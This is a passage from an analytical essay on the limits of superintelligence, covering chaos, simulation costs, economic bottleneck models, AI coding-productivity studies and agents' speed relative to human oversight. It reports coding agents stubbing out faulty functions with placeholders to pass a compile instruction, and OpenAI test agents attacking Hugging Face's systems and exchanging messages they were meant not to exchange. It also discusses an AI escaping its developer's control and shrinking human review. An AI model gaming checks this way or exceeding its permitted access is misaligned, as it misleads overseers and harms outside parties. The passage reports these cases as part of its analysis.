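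In a companion essay, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) consider an AI that obeys the laws of physics but has arbitrary amounts of computation, memory and bandwidth. They argue that chaos limits some of its abilities. They acknowledge that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. For example, a forecaster can know a city's average July rainfall years ahead. In some systems, however, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

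### The weather

Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on the local climate. A simulation that no longer matches the real weather still produces definite storms and sunny spells, but in the wrong places. Its typical error is then about 41 per cent larger (a factor of √2) than the error from always predicting the average. Forecasters reduce this problem by running many simulations from slightly different starting states and reporting the range of results, which remains somewhat useful for longer.

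AI has improved these forecasts. In 2024 Google DeepMind's GenCast, which learned from four decades of past weather, beat the leading conventional system on about 97 per cent of the measures its makers compared, in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. It produced a forecast in about eight minutes on one chip. GenCast still starts from conventional estimates of the current weather, so it depends on the same satellites, balloons and weather stations.

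The simple formula probably overstates how much better measurement would improve weather forecasts, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large ones. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues published simulations suggesting that reducing the initial errors tenfold would extend forecasts by up to five days, but that day-to-day forecasts could not reach much beyond two weeks no matter how good the data were.

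Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged this limit in 2025 using GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model. They adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts until the results matched the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less error at ten days, on average, and kept some skill beyond 30 days. No forecaster could have made these adjustments at the time, because they depended on the later weather. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into a different AI model, the improvement was much smaller, so some of the adjustments must have compensated for GraphCast's faults. The true limit may be further off than two weeks, but reaching it would still require better data.

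### Molecules that cost too much to simulate

Chemists often know the relevant laws but lack the computing power to calculate what follows from them. Schrödinger's equation describes the electrons in a molecule very accurately. But electrons repel one another, so where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are. An exact description therefore needs a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons.

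If a program divides space into ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible places, two have a million joint arrangements, and N have 1,000^N. A water molecule has 10 electrons, which makes 10^30 arrangements. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, together have 28 electrons and 10^84 arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Because electrons are interchangeable, the true totals are smaller, but they still grow exponentially. A machine 10^19 times as powerful as all of today's computers together could handle only about six more electrons than they can with this method.

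In practice, chemists give up some accuracy. Density functional theory, the most popular shortcut, uses only the density of electrons at each point in space. On the same grid this takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. In principle the density is enough to determine a molecule's lowest energy, but nobody has a usable exact formula for the part of the calculation that covers the more complicated effects of electrons on one another. The simplest approximation often gets a semiconductor's band gap wrong by a factor of two. The band gap is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, and it determines, for example, the colour of an LED.

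A method called GW is much more accurate but still misses the band gap of zinc oxide by about 11 per cent. Its computing time grows roughly as N^4, where N is the number of electrons, compared with N^3 for the simpler method. If a computer needs 1 minute for 100 electrons with the simpler method and 100 minutes with GW, it will need about two years for 10,000 electrons with the simpler method and 19,000 years with GW.

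A frictionless AI could solve the exact equation at once without these approximations, while a finite AI would have to find better approximations, and nobody knows how much better they can get. Quantum computers may eventually simulate some molecules without the exponential growth in computation. Machine learning can also avoid the full calculation when there is enough data. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of many proteins well without simulating how they fold, but it was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

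Experiments would remain necessary even with a perfect simulator, because the simulator needs an accurate description of what it is simulating. Adding one phosphorus atom for every million silicon atoms makes silicon conduct electricity more than a million times better at room temperature. An AI that knows only that a chip is made of silicon therefore cannot predict how well it will conduct, however exact its calculations. Similarly, it cannot predict a drug's effect on a patient without knowing a good deal about that patient's body. It could simulate thousands of candidate drugs and discard most of them, as researchers already do with new materials, but it could not shorten a trial that needs to follow patients for a year.

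### Steering without a forecast

People also achieve things in chaotic surroundings without predicting what those surroundings will do. Heninger explains that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that brings it back, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. He still concludes that nobody can plan to do consistently well if they can't predict what will happen. Several commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* think his example refutes him. One says professionals can play for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by fatigue.

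Frequent corrections can take the place of a long forecast. A device with a camera could measure the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and give it a precise nudge. The error would grow to half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the device would correct it again. This could keep the ball on a chosen path indefinitely, although nobody using the same camera could forecast four bounces without the nudges. Fusion reactors confine turbulent plasma with control systems that are very fast but not especially sophisticated. An upside-down pendulum will even stay upright without any measurement if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

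Acting in zero time therefore helps more against chaos than thinking in zero time. An AI that could correct every error as it arose would seldom need a long forecast, as long as it had sensors and motors in the right places. Real AIs have to get these corrections to the right place in time. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page from AI Impacts, which also published Heninger's essay, accepts that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but says they would have to adjust their methods daily. Another AI Impacts page explains that corrections must arrive faster than the errors grow and must be of the same kind as the disturbances that cause them. If chaos in a human brain amplified the random motion of atoms at every scale, anyone trying to control that person exactly would need to make atom-sized corrections inside the person's head.

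Nobody knows whether brains amplify noise in this way, and manipulation does not require such exact control. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that people already manipulate one another without being superintelligent. Another finds some comfort in the possibility that an AI would have to keep intervening, because a few days in the countryside might then clear a person's mind of its influence.

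An AI can also choose plans that don't depend on a forecast. People built roofs long before they could predict rain, and a dispatcher who can't predict traffic can send the van an hour early. Chaos does count against stories in which an AI's remark changes the tone its listener takes with the next person, starting a chain of events that ends in a secret weapons factory. AI Impacts calls this sort of plan ridiculous because no intelligence could make the necessary predictions. Bribing someone and checking that they have done the job takes much less foresight.

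*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos proves too much, because if unpredictable surroundings made effective planning impossible, people could not plan effectively either. The argument would be reassuring only if it showed that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. According to the essay, there is no good reason to assume this, although it does not establish how many regularities remain to be found.

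An AI in a conflict would only need to do better than its human opponents. In the comments on Heninger's essay, a sceptic replies that even an unlimited Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones, and that an AI without the right information and tools is in a similar position. His opponent answers that people who aren't worried about AI are trying to give it as many stones as they can. The opponent also observes that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, though testing, manufacture and approval may take a year or more, so the example supports both sides.

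### How much room there is above human prediction

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala uses research on human experts to ask how close people are to the limits of prediction. He accepts that the limits are real, but points out that this does not mean people are near them.

People develop expertise in fields where patterns are stable and they learn of their mistakes quickly. Weather forecasting and chess meet these conditions, while stockbroking and clinical psychology mostly do not. How predictable a field is also depends on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork until meteorologists developed the modern theory, so a field that seems unpredictable to people might not seem so to an AI.

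Sotala's best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Greece would still be in the EU on a certain date. The project scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2, with 0.5 for random guessing. At the end of the first year its best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. By the end of the second year the superforecasters scored 0.07, the same as someone who always gave a probability of 81 per cent to the outcome that happened. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead.

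Many of the top forecasters spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts and had no special knowledge of most of the subjects. The other participants must therefore have fallen well short of what was possible with public information. Sotala sees further room for improvement in how people simulate events in their heads, usually with about three causes and six steps. He cites a professor who predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism by considering only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The professor's main mistake was to expect the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised. An AI with a larger working memory could include many more causes and correct its model after each mistake.

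This is reasonable evidence that an AI could forecast better than most people, but weaker evidence about how far it could surpass the best human forecasters. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that the advantage shrinks for long-term goals, where even the best planner has to rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that good rules of thumb are also hard to find, and that leaders may owe their jobs to other qualities, such as charisma. It expects chaos to make a superintelligence's advantage over people smaller than it might seem, but not close to zero.

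Sotala notes that forecasts of world politics are reasonably accurate up to about a year ahead and fall towards chance at three to five years. This could be a limit for any forecaster, including an AI, or only for humans. We can't tell which from the contest that produced these forecasts, because all the entrants were human.

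## Economic models and field studies of bottlenecks

Better forecasts would not make a clinical trial finish sooner, so we also need to know what free and instant thinking would achieve if everything else stayed slow. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the basic answer in 1967, when he argued that splitting a program among many processors would speed it up less than supporters of the approach hoped.

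### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes a time T, and an AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast. The rest takes as long as before, so the new time is (1 − p)T + pT/s. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s tends to zero and the speed-up tends to 1/(1 − p). If 90 per cent of a project becomes instantaneous, the whole project runs only ten times faster.

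If a project takes 90 days of design followed by 10 days of laboratory tests, an AI that designs ten times as fast as people finishes it in 19 days. One that designs a thousand times as fast needs a little over 10 days, and a frictionless AI needs exactly 10. The tenfold speedup therefore saves 81 of the 90 days that infinite speed would save. People designed one mRNA vaccine in two days and then spent a year testing and making it, so instant design would have saved about half a per cent of the time.

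The law assumes that a project's steps are fixed. An AI with unlimited time to think might find a way to skip half of the laboratory tests, and the project would then run 20 times as fast. People may also change what they attempt. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with a faster computer usually tackle a bigger problem rather than finish the old one sooner.

### Unlimited thinking with a fixed stock of machines

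Amdahl's law also leaves out substitution. A laboratory can often do with fewer machines if its staff plan their experiments better. Economists describe this with a production function, such as

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and laboratories, and L is cognitive labour. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and ρ, which cannot exceed 1, describes how easily one input replaces the other.

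With α = 0.5, ρ = −1 and K = 1, the function becomes Y = 2L/(1 + L). Output is 1 when L is 1, about 1.8 when L is 10, and 1.98 when L is 100. Raising L from 1 to infinity only doubles output. The formula is Amdahl's law again, for a project in which half the work becomes L times as fast.

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and output approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) × K. When ρ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling. (The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, so economists use its limit, Y = K^α × L^(1−α).) Economists often give the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ, and the ceiling exists whenever σ is below 1. The table uses α = 0.5 and K = 1.

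| ρ | σ | Output if L is 100 | Output if L is a million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

Small differences in ρ therefore lead to very different forecasts. With ρ at −0.1, a frictionless AI would also be a poor guide to what a merely powerful one could achieve, since a million times as much cognitive labour gets only about a tenth of the way to the ceiling. Nobody has observed an economy with that much cognitive labour, so any figure in that column assumes that a relationship measured over a small range holds over a vastly larger one.

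What people do after AI takes over some of their work also matters. In the model of research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI can do a share a of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. With unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed

H / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

where H is the amount of human labour and σ is below 1. If a is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, this is 100 times what the same people could do alone, while Amdahl's law would give ten. The difference arises because people leave the automated tasks and put ten times as much effort into the remaining tenth. That helps only where extra effort makes a step more productive, and ten times as many biologists cannot make a cell culture grow ten times as fast.

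### How long the slow steps stay slow

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied this reasoning to AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed that people discuss the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He listed factors that could limit a very intelligent AI, including the speed of the outside world, missing data, human institutions and the laws of physics.

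Amodei expected that intelligence would eventually overcome many of these obstacles, but not the limits set by physics. He guessed that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He was very sceptical of 100 years' progress in a single year, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished. His tenfold speedup matches Amdahl's law for a field where a shortage of thinking causes 90 per cent of the delay, but it is an informed guess, and he did not measure that share.

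The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slow steps to last much longer. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. They argue that adoption takes decades even if progress in methods can be "arbitrarily sped up". Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station because they needed to redesign their buildings, reorganise the work and retrain their staff.

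Narayanan and Kapoor give similar examples from AI. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours, while developers of self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving, because crashes are dangerous. A hospital program for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, although it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

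Much of this delay comes from decisions that people could make differently. A government could approve drugs faster in an emergency, and a firm afraid of its competitors might accept more mistakes. The argument also concerns AI that people choose to adopt. An AI acting against its developers' wishes would not wait for a hospital to change its procedures, though it would still need money, equipment and information.

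The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), disputes the assumption that a self-improving AI would improve at an accelerating rate, partly because good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that maintaining the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that the part of a process that is hardest to improve can hold up the whole, that physical resources run out, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains at tasks such as chess.

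The last point depends on the unit of measurement. Chess ratings rise by a roughly constant amount each time computing power doubles, but a player with a 400-point rating lead can expect to score ten times as much as the opponent, and one with an 800-point lead a hundred times as much. Linear growth in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the ratio of expected scores, and neither scale measures how much harm or good a stronger system could do. Thorstad's argument is more persuasive as a reason to ask for evidence from people who predict runaway growth than as proof that growth will stay modest.

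Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2025 that AI could work around bottlenecks. He argued that estimates of ρ from ordinary industries are a poor guide to an economy with vastly more cognitive labour, because firms can replace one input with another more easily when they have time to reorganise. In AI research, clever systems could choose better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop unpromising ones early. There may also be several routes to much better AI, and progress needs only one of them to be free of bottlenecks.

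That final step weakens the comparison with Amdahl's project, where every task is compulsory. But having ten routes does not remove the ceiling if each route has one, and Davidson did not identify a route that certainly has none. Physical capital can also grow. Doubling K in the production function doubles the ceiling, so an AI that could direct the building of new machines would raise the ceiling as fast as machines can build machines.

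### Whether AI can speed up AI research

The disagreement is easiest to test in AI research, where the scarce physical input is the computing power needed for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether cognitive labour can replace computing power. They collected figures on wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When researchers become more expensive relative to computing power, a firm that can easily replace one with the other will buy more computing power per researcher. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the size of this shift.

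The first model gave a σ of 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 and no ceiling. But a developer with a larger flagship model needs larger experiments to test ideas for it, so the second model used the number of experiments near that scale that each firm could run. This gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

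In the model, an explosion of software progress is plausible if the first result is right. If σ is below 1, the explosion requires each improvement in algorithms to make the next proportional improvement easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is unlikely, because human researchers alone could then have set off the explosion.

The data cannot show which model is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant throughout the data, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

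Both also wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) with seven other economists and AI researchers. The paper presents a broader model and describes the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive. It examines when better AI would keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in staff or computing power, which it calls a self-sustaining acceleration. Automating all AI research would not guarantee this, because ideas might become harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them.

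The condition is that the product of three elasticities must exceed 1. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by one per cent. The three describe a loop in which research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the second at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems into one score. The third must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

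Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold over the same period would have required roughly an elevenfold gain. They think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling would mean only about 4 per cent a point.

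The conclusion depends on the other numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure and nothing else changed, the first elasticity would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, just below their rough estimate of 9 per cent. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. They expect the gain per point to increase as AI improves, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

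AI might also help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI keeps improving just one of them. As the computation needed for that process approaches zero, overall efficiency levels off near twice its original level. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. During one, it could be hard to tell whether progress would continue. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related point with a different model, in which AI can progress rapidly without amplifying its own progress, and can also begin to amplify it before anyone sees an acceleration.

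### From written code to released software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI already writes a lot of it and developers record each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It covers AI tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents that edit code under supervision, and agents that work alone until a task is finished.

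They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and followed both for about 30 weeks. The table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to the main program.

| Stage | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
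|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. This pattern fits a σ of about 0.25 between the code that reaches a stage and the human effort at that stage, the value in the first row of the earlier table of ceilings. Even if the incoming code had a weight of 0.9 in the production function, an unlimited supply of it would raise the stage's output to only about 2.2 times its original level.

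Amdahl's law leads to a similar conclusion. If a release were a fixed project and only code-writing had sped up, by a factor of 17.3, then a rise in releases to 1.30 times the old level would imply that writing code originally took about a quarter of the time. Making it instantaneous would raise releases to 1.32 times the old level. This is only an illustration, since the tools also help with later stages.

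Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, sharply in two, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the additional apps were poor, or people need longer to discover and adopt good ones. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, and a frictionless AI could by itself solve only the problem of poor apps.

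The developers chose whether to adopt AI, and they may have done so just as they expected to be busy. This is less worrying because similar comparisons for two ordinary coding tools found very small effects. The main sample covers only public projects, and the estimate for releases leaves out the many developers who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. A count of releases also does not measure what they contain. A team that publishes monthly will still publish twelve updates a year if each contains twice as many improvements, so the true gain could be larger than 30 per cent. The working paper by Demirer and colleagues has not been peer reviewed.

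### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period at one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and the main estimates use the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.

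Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase was due to AI. When He and colleagues compared developers only with coworkers in the same calendar month, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI at the level of use in April 2026. Most of that came from accumulated use, not from the first month with the tools. Two other statistical methods gave smaller average effects of adoption, of about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time.

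The extra work fell to reviewers, who read code before it becomes part of the product. The company's pull requests more than tripled while its reviewers increased by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to completion. Amdahl's law would lead us to expect this kind of queue when one step speeds up and the next does not.

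The company then changed the slow step, code review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a person left a written comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewed about 84 per cent by the end, up from 19. Neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of follow-up repairs rose, so there was no sign of a sudden fall in quality. These measures would not detect slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair in two years.

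Human review became a bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but the company found a way around it within months, as Forethought would predict. It did so partly by having people check less. If slow human checks help keep powerful AI safe, we cannot assume that organisations will preserve them once they hold up work.

The company was also a favourable case because it was enthusiastic about AI, had no limit on spending and owned many recently written programs. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in program collections created since 2022, but the 12 per cent increase in older ones was not statistically significant. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending per developer on one of the main tools rose twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The study did not measure the value of the additional code.

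### How hard particular technologies are to build

The production functions and software studies cannot show how soon an AI could build a particular dangerous machine. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought much harder about how capable AI might become than about how difficult specific technologies are to develop. According to the article, automated AI research would plausibly produce systems far better than human experts quickly, but it is less certain that such systems could deliver molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a few years, as some forecasts claim.

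One proposal is to choose and exactly define a single technology, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onward. Researchers would then state how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control. They would use these assumptions to estimate how long development would take or what resources it would need. By varying the assumptions, they could see whether faster thinking makes much difference, or whether most of the time is spent waiting for materials, energy and tests.

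Engineers have sometimes made good estimates of this kind. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it selected successful examples and that the full record may look worse. It found only one public analysis that combines such engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system built by abundant robot labour. Binder estimates that the system could double in size in weeks. If that is right, physical capital in the production function would not stay fixed for long.

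If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build a technology within three years, a billion cleverer ones presumably could too. Nobody would need to predict exactly how a superintelligence thinks to draw that conclusion. An estimate that the expert-level AIs would fail is weaker evidence about cleverer ones, because they might find a method the estimators had missed.

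## Speed and scale observed in AI agents

If staff need ten minutes to notice a problem and shut a system down, a system that does its damage in one minute is as hard to stop as one that does it instantly. This part of the case for danger therefore applies to any AI with a large enough advantage over the people who oversee it, even if it isn't frictionless.

An AI that thinks at human speed could still have an advantage if it had enough copies to hold thousands of phone conversations at once. But a drone under its control would not turn any faster, and the AI would learn little about people who met in a room without electronics. How large an advantage it needs depends on the task and on the defenders, who may have their own AI.

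### Machine speed and human oversight

Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic gap" for a difference in speed between a process and whatever controls it. A controller that reacts late works from old information, like someone who keeps oversteering a boat because it responds slowly. Nothing changes if the process and the controller both become ten times as fast, so the danger comes when only the process speeds up.

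Competition can widen the gap. By 2010 trading programs could buy and sell shares in under 10 milliseconds, and Sandberg cites claims that a one-millisecond lead was worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A firm competing at that speed can't wait for a person to check each trade. In 2013 oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the 1973 Yom Kippur war, because checking what the tweet meant would have taken too long.

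The best-known failure of this kind is the US stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to a report that the two US market regulators published that September, a mutual fund began selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at 2:32 p.m. The fund had set its program to keep sales at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the fast programs traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The futures price fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

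At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Their price then steadied and began to recover, although many individual shares kept falling for several minutes. At the lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day, and shares had lost roughly a trillion dollars. Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. People still disagree about the causes. The Chicago exchange disputed the regulators' emphasis on the fund, and US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with contributing to the fall by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

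None of these programs was intelligent. The fund used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, and this proxy became unreliable when the fast programs started trading with each other. Nobody could have diagnosed the problem in four and a half minutes, but a rule people had written beforehand worked. Another rule did not help, because it was set to halt the whole stock market only after a 10 per cent fall. Sandberg warns that such circuit-breakers stop only the events their designers described and may give a false sense of security about everything else.

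### Writing speed and the port of Bun

Language models write in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In 2025 commercial services commonly generated 50 to 200 tokens a second, and some that used specialised chips exceeded 1,000. A person speaks about 2.5 words a second, so a model generating 100 tokens a second is about 30 times as fast, and one generating 1,000 is about 300 times. Bostrom's speed superintelligence, in the slower of his two examples, is 10,000 times as fast as a human. Each token depends on the ones before it, so adding computers allows more copies to run but does much less to speed up a single copy.

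A model's writing speed is a poor guide to how soon it will finish a job. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how AI agents translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an unreleased version of an Anthropic model. The agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with about 64 working at once at the peak. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. That would make the agents about 33 times as fast in elapsed time, but nobody ran the comparison.

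At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that speed they could have written the million or so lines in the final version in 13 hours, but the port took 20 times as long. None of the first version worked. By the third day the agents faced about 16,000 compiler errors, faults that prevent a program from being built, and they spent most of the remaining time on repairs. When Sumner asked them to make every part of the program compile, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders. This satisfied the instruction without fixing the functions, so he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.

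The port was a favourable case because the old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, and Bun already had tests that made about a million checks. Even so, the port introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. On 8 July, eight weeks after the agents finished, the new version was still available only as a test release, though Anthropic's coding tool had been using it since 17 June. The programmer Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 source files in the new language inside the tool.

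### Thirty thousand copies

Developers can also run more copies of an agent, which is easier than making one copy faster. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. Both articles rely on Anthropic's own report, and the number of agents does not measure how much useful work they do.

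Copies of an agent cost money to run. The port of Bun cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. If 64 agents had worked throughout, this would come to about $230 per agent per day, and at that rate 30,000 agents would cost about $7 million a day. Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower than its prices. An AI that had escaped its developer's control would have to earn or steal the computing power to run this many copies, while a frictionless AI would get it for nothing.

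### Messages between agents

Agents that work together can also interfere with each other's work. About two minutes after Sumner set his agents to translate all the files, they began setting aside, restoring and erasing one another's unfinished changes. He banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four separate copies of the project. But the agents still shared one machine. A single slow search could freeze its disk for minutes, and the machine crashed several times when it ran out of space.

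Cooperation worked better in a smaller experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that worked on a problem in AI safety research and shared their findings in a common forum. They recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap they were meant to close, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, whereas two people working ordinary hours would have worked for about 80. The agents therefore seem to have achieved less per hour than the people, although the last part of a gap is often the hardest to close. Working day and night, nine agents could complete 800 hours of work in less than four days.

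Agents have also communicated on a large scale without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

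The messages averaged roughly ten a minute over about five days. Five people reading around the clock, at half a minute per message, could have kept up if they had known where to look. This traffic did not require unlimited bandwidth. The investigation afterwards was harder, because three people had six days at OpenAI's offices to make sense of more than a thousand extremely long records. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 in computing credit.

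### What time horizons measure

METR's best-known measure of reliability is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has an AI attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the AI will succeed half the time.

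In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released March 2023) and about three and a half hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's result for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "at least" 16 hours. These figures measure how long the tasks take humans, and an AI might finish such a task in a few minutes, or run for days and fail.

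The 16-hour figure is a lower bound because METR has few tasks that take people longer than that. If it had five and an AI completed three, the success rate would be 60 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and it described its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. A correction to the statistical method in March 2026 also lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Tasks that a computer can score also leave out a lot of ordinary work, such as finding out what a customer wants.

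In a simple model of how errors build up over a long task, an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work and has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that would take a human 16 hours.

| Time the task takes a person | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% |
| 8 hours | 71% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% |

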